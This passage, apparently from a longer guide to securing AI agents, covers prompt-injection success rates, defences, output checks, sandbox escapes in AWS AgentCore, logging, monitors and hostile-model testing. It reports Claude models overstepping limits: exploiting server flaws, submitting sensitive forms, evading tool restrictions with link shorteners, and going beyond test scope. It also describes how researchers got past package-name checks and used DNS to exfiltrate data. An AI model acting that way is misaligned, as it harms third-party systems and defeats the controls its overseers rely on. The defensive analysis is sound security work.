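Open-ended tasks also make attacks easier. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. On banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the user specified the task fully, 23.2% when the user left some of it open, and 66.7% when the user let the agent choose what action to take. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the order was broadly the same in the other settings tested.

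Developers can't solve this by asking the model to restrain itself. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how well four models managed their own use of privileges, with 500 attacks on each model in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agent worked step by step, and 79.05% when it planned first. The more capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's.

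A stricter approach is to set the agent's plan before the model reads any untrusted data, then enforce it with ordinary code. This is safer, but the agent completes fewer tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested one such design, CaMeL, with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Without a defence, 45% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 70% of its tasks while under attack. With CaMeL, those figures fell to 5% and 32.5%. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75% of its tasks. On those numbers, PromptArmor would be the better choice if attackers never adapted, but it relies on a model to recognise the attack.

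*SIEVE* (2025) found a similar loss of usefulness with IPIGuard, another defence that plans tool calls in advance. IPIGuard had the lowest attack success rate in one comparison, but the agent completed only 42.5% of its tasks even when nobody was attacking. The paper's own method, which checks selectively, preserved 97.5% of the tasks and let through 5.94% of the attacks, a rate that may be acceptable for an extra layer of defence but not for a security boundary.

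A developer can set narrow permissions in advance for the mail agent or the code checker and lose little, because each repeats a few known jobs. A general office assistant is harder to restrict, because its owner has to accept either more refused tasks or more risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest starting with little access and extending it in stages as the owner learns how the agent behaves. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges, so that a manipulated model can't give itself more access.

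### What official guidance still lacks

NIST has not yet produced the practical guide for agents that it proposed in February 2026. Booth and colleagues planned to build example systems in a laboratory and publish the details, and their concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October Booth (2026) continued the institute's series on agents with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

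NIST advises companies to build on existing identity standards now, although it expects those standards to change. Its laboratory project covers only agents that a company runs itself, not those from outside. A shop has little control over an agent that a customer sends to place an order, and if the customer has given the agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

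## Checking what the agent produces and testing the controls

Narrow permissions can't stop the mail agent from paying a false refund, so a developer also needs controls that apply after the model produces output. Reiner recommends output checks, fixed rules, resource caps and a sandbox for any code the model runs.

### Checking a branch name

Reiner recommends output validation to stop a branch name from carrying a second command to the server. This means "verifying, sanitizing, and filtering" what the model writes before anything acts on it. He doesn't describe the check for this case, but it could work as follows.

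1. The model proposes a name, such as "fix-login-check".
2. Fixed code tests the name against a short rule. It may contain only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, must start with a letter, and may not exceed 50 characters.
3. If the name breaks the rule, the code discards it and uses the run number instead. It doesn't try to repair the name by deleting characters, because what remains could still be harmful.
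4. If the name passes, the code hands it to Git as a separate piece of data. No command interpreter reads it, so a character that the rule wrongly allowed still can't start a second command.

The name has to start with a letter because many programs treat text that begins with a hyphen as an option, and an option can change what a command does even if no second command is added.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had to correct a check of this kind twice in 2026. A function in its AgentCore toolkit installs software packages for an agent, and it put each package name into a command line. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports how Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust got past the original check, which rejected five characters but missed another that also ends a command. AWS's bulletin on the flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), adds that an attacker could pass options that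 fetched packages from a third party's server. AWS then switched to a pattern describing permitted names, but the pattern accepted almost anything in the part of a name that lists optional extras, and Garcia got through again. The July version has a stricter pattern and makes the interpreter read each name as plain text.

AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. Reiner also treats text from a model as untrusted input.

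A format check won't catch a malicious package whose name is correctly written. For the earlier flaw, AWS suggested a fixed list of approved names, which would also exclude such packages. With branch names, a developer can go further and have the program generate every name from the run number instead of letting the model choose, though the names would be less descriptive.

Reiner's example of sanitising is removing HTML tags and other formatting codes from the model's text. If the shop's staff read the mail agent's drafts in a web browser, this stops the browser from running code that an attacker has hidden in a draft, but it doesn't remove false statements.

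### A report that no format check can judge

If an attacker gets the review agent to report that insecure code has no problems, the report will still be correctly formatted. Reiner doesn't list output validation as a defense against this attack. He recommends limiting the decisions the model makes, but fixed rules can't fully replace its judgment of whether code is secure. A conventional scanner can find some defects, such as a password written into the code, but the company uses a model because scanners miss others.

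Fixed rules can still determine what the report allows. The company could let the agent add checks but never remove one. If the agent reports a defect, someone has to deal with it before the code can go into the product. If it reports none, the code still goes through the usual scanner and human review. A manipulated report then deprives the company of the agent's help without weakening the checks it already had. This arrangement also saves less work, because people still review the code the agent has passed.

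Rules can also have gaps. In July 2026, Willison described how Anthropic lets its Claude chatbot's web page tool open only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. This is meant to stop an attacker from making the model write private data into a new address and visit it. Ayush Paul found that the tool also accepted some other addresses, but a developer can permanently close a gap like this.

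### Sandboxes and the credentials inside them

A sandbox is an environment that isolates running code from the rest of the system. In the AWS case, Garcia's commands stayed inside the sandbox. But customers could attach a role, which is an AWS identity with its own permissions, to the sandbox. If they had, the commands could read the role's temporary credentials, and an attacker could then do anything the role allowed. In its bulletins, AWS confirms that an attacker could run commands but doesn't mention the credentials.

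BeyondTrust's undated post *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* points out that this type of sandbox works without a role, and that without one it has no credentials to steal. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing privileged access, but following this advice requires no product. The post also explains that anyone with one particular AWS permission can run commands with full control inside an agent's environment and read its credentials. These commands don't pass through the model, so its guardrails never run.

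A sandbox can also leave code with a way to reach the internet. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code in a mode AWS had advertised as "complete isolation" could still look up internet addresses. The researchers used those lookups to send data out and control the sandbox remotely. By late April, AWS had closed the route for sending data out.

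### Caps and logs

Reiner wants limits on model calls, running time and other resources. One cap for the whole system lets a single attacker use up everyone's allowance, so a developer should divide it. If 20 repositories share 200 model calls a day, a limit of ten each leaves 190 for the others even if an attacker uses up one repository's share. The shop can also cap refunds. With a limit of $500 a day, an attacker who controls the model for three days can take at most $1,500, though genuine customers may have to wait on a busy day.

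How long the attacker has depends on monitoring, which Reiner lists among the defences against conventional attacks. Default logs may not be enough. According to BeyondTrust, AWS's standard log records when someone creates a code sandbox but not when someone uses it. The owner can turn on logging of who ran code and when, but needs another setting to store the code itself. The most detailed log also stores the code's output, including any stolen credentials, so the owner has to restrict who can read it.

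Searching logs is hard at scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them without finding another case as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 working years. Using a model as the reviewer is risky when an attacker is involved, because the log of an injection contains the injected text, which could also manipulate the reviewer.

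Logs show damage only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an action before the tool runs if it detects a model trying to escape a test environment. The monitor then ends the task and alerts a person.

### Why Reiner also recommends guardrails

In 2024, Reiner told developers, "Don't rely on alignment or a system prompt to enforce security." Alignment here means training a model to refuse harmful requests. In 2025, he listed guardrails and adversarial testing as mitigations for every attack that goes through the model. This is consistent with his earlier advice because he asks for several layers of protection and says that no single one is enough. Guardrails reduce how many attacks succeed, and the controls around the model limit what a successful attack can do.

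Suppose an attack works once in 100 tries, and a guardrail stops nine out of ten attempts that would have worked. The success rate per try falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls from 63% to about 10%, but it reaches 63% again after 1,000 tries. The attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, which gives the shop more failed attempts to notice, although an attacker who learns which wordings get through will need fewer.

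A developer can tell whether a design relies on a guardrail as a security boundary by asking what happens when the guardrail fails. If the shop would issue one false refund, the guardrail is an extra layer. But if every customer's orders would be exposed, the shop is using the guardrail as a boundary and needs a database permission there instead.

### When to ask a person

Human approval can catch a false claim that no rule can judge, but only if the person has time to examine it. Suppose the shop pays 300 refunds a day and an employee spends 20 seconds approving each. This work takes 100 minutes, nearly all of it spent on genuine claims, and encourages the habit of clicking "allow" that NIST warned about. If the shop requires approval only for the 15 largest refunds, the employee can spend five minutes on each and finish in 75 minutes. An attacker can keep claims small to avoid review, so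 the shop still needs the daily cap.

The employee also has to see what they are approving, as the hidden instructions in the IBM team's test showed. Fixed code should display the customer's full message and the amount and recipient taken directly from the refund request. A summary written by the model can't replace these details, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the summary.

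### When no attacker is present

Reiner's account starts with someone who wants to manipulate the model, but an agent can also exceed its limits without being manipulated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did this on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-reading tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

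A guardrail that looks for injections would have found nothing, because no outsider had planted instructions. Limiting Claude's credentials would probably have done little about the server flaw or the restricted data, since those weaknesses were in other organisations' systems and Claude needed only a connection to reach them. Treating agent security as a matter of identity leaves a gap, because an agent with no privileged account can still do damage on the open web.

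Reiner's other controls fit better. A fixed rule that let the tool read pages but not submit forms would have stopped the form submission. A list of permitted sites would have blocked many of the other actions, provided it was applied to the final destination of shortened links as well as the address Claude wrote. A sandbox with no internet connection would have prevented all four kinds of action. Anthropic chose a similar remedy, cutting live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A company whose agent needs the web doesn't have that option.

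Someone also has to confirm that the connection is off. In the four break-ins Anthropic described in September, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of that test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the model was asked to hack and ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate doesn't indicate how an office agent would behave.

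The model's behaviour still matters. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a security vendor's commentary on an Anthropic disclosure, notes that Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the open internet, then abandoned that conclusion through further reasoning. A newer internal model concluded that the target was real and stopped. Sophos recommends fixed controls wherever possible, with guardrails and system prompts as additional protection.

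### Testing with a hostile model

Reiner calls for continuous testing against known attack techniques. Testing only against known attacks can make a system look safer than it is, as happened with the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. A failed attack also doesn't show whether the model resisted it or another control stopped it.

A developer can test the other controls separately by replacing the model with a short script that requests the most damaging actions available. Safin and colleagues did something similar when they replaced an approving agent with a routine that forged approvals. The script needs no jailbreak, and it also covers harm that involves no attacker, because the reason for a request makes no difference to the controls. For the shop's mail agent, the record might look like this.

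| Action the script requests | Control that should stop it | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Open another customer's order | Database permission | Misuse of this customer's own data |
| Refund more than the order cost | Check in the refund tool | A false refund up to the full price |
| Send a reply to a stranger | Code that takes the address from the customer's account | False information sent to the customer |
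| Look up orders endlessly | Cap on tool calls per message | No answer to that message |
| Save a false note about refunds | Refund tool that ignores the agent's memory | Misleading replies later on |

The last column lists what the shop accepts by running the agent. If the shop is unwilling to accept an entry, it can add an approval step, lower a cap or remove the tool.

The developer then puts the real model back and runs attacks alongside ordinary work. If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (1 − 0.05^(1/100), at 95% confidence). The ordinary work is needed because an agent that refuses every refund would pass any test that counted only attacks. The developer should run the same messages with and without the controls and compare how many the agent handles correctly.

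Testing needs to be repeated after any repair and after any change to the model, tools or permissions. A retest needs new variations as well as the old attack, because AWS's April fix would have passed a test that used only Garcia's original package name. A change in permissions can matter even when the code stays the same. If a sandbox that had no role had been given one, Garcia's flaw would have let an attacker steal credentials instead of remaining a contained problem.
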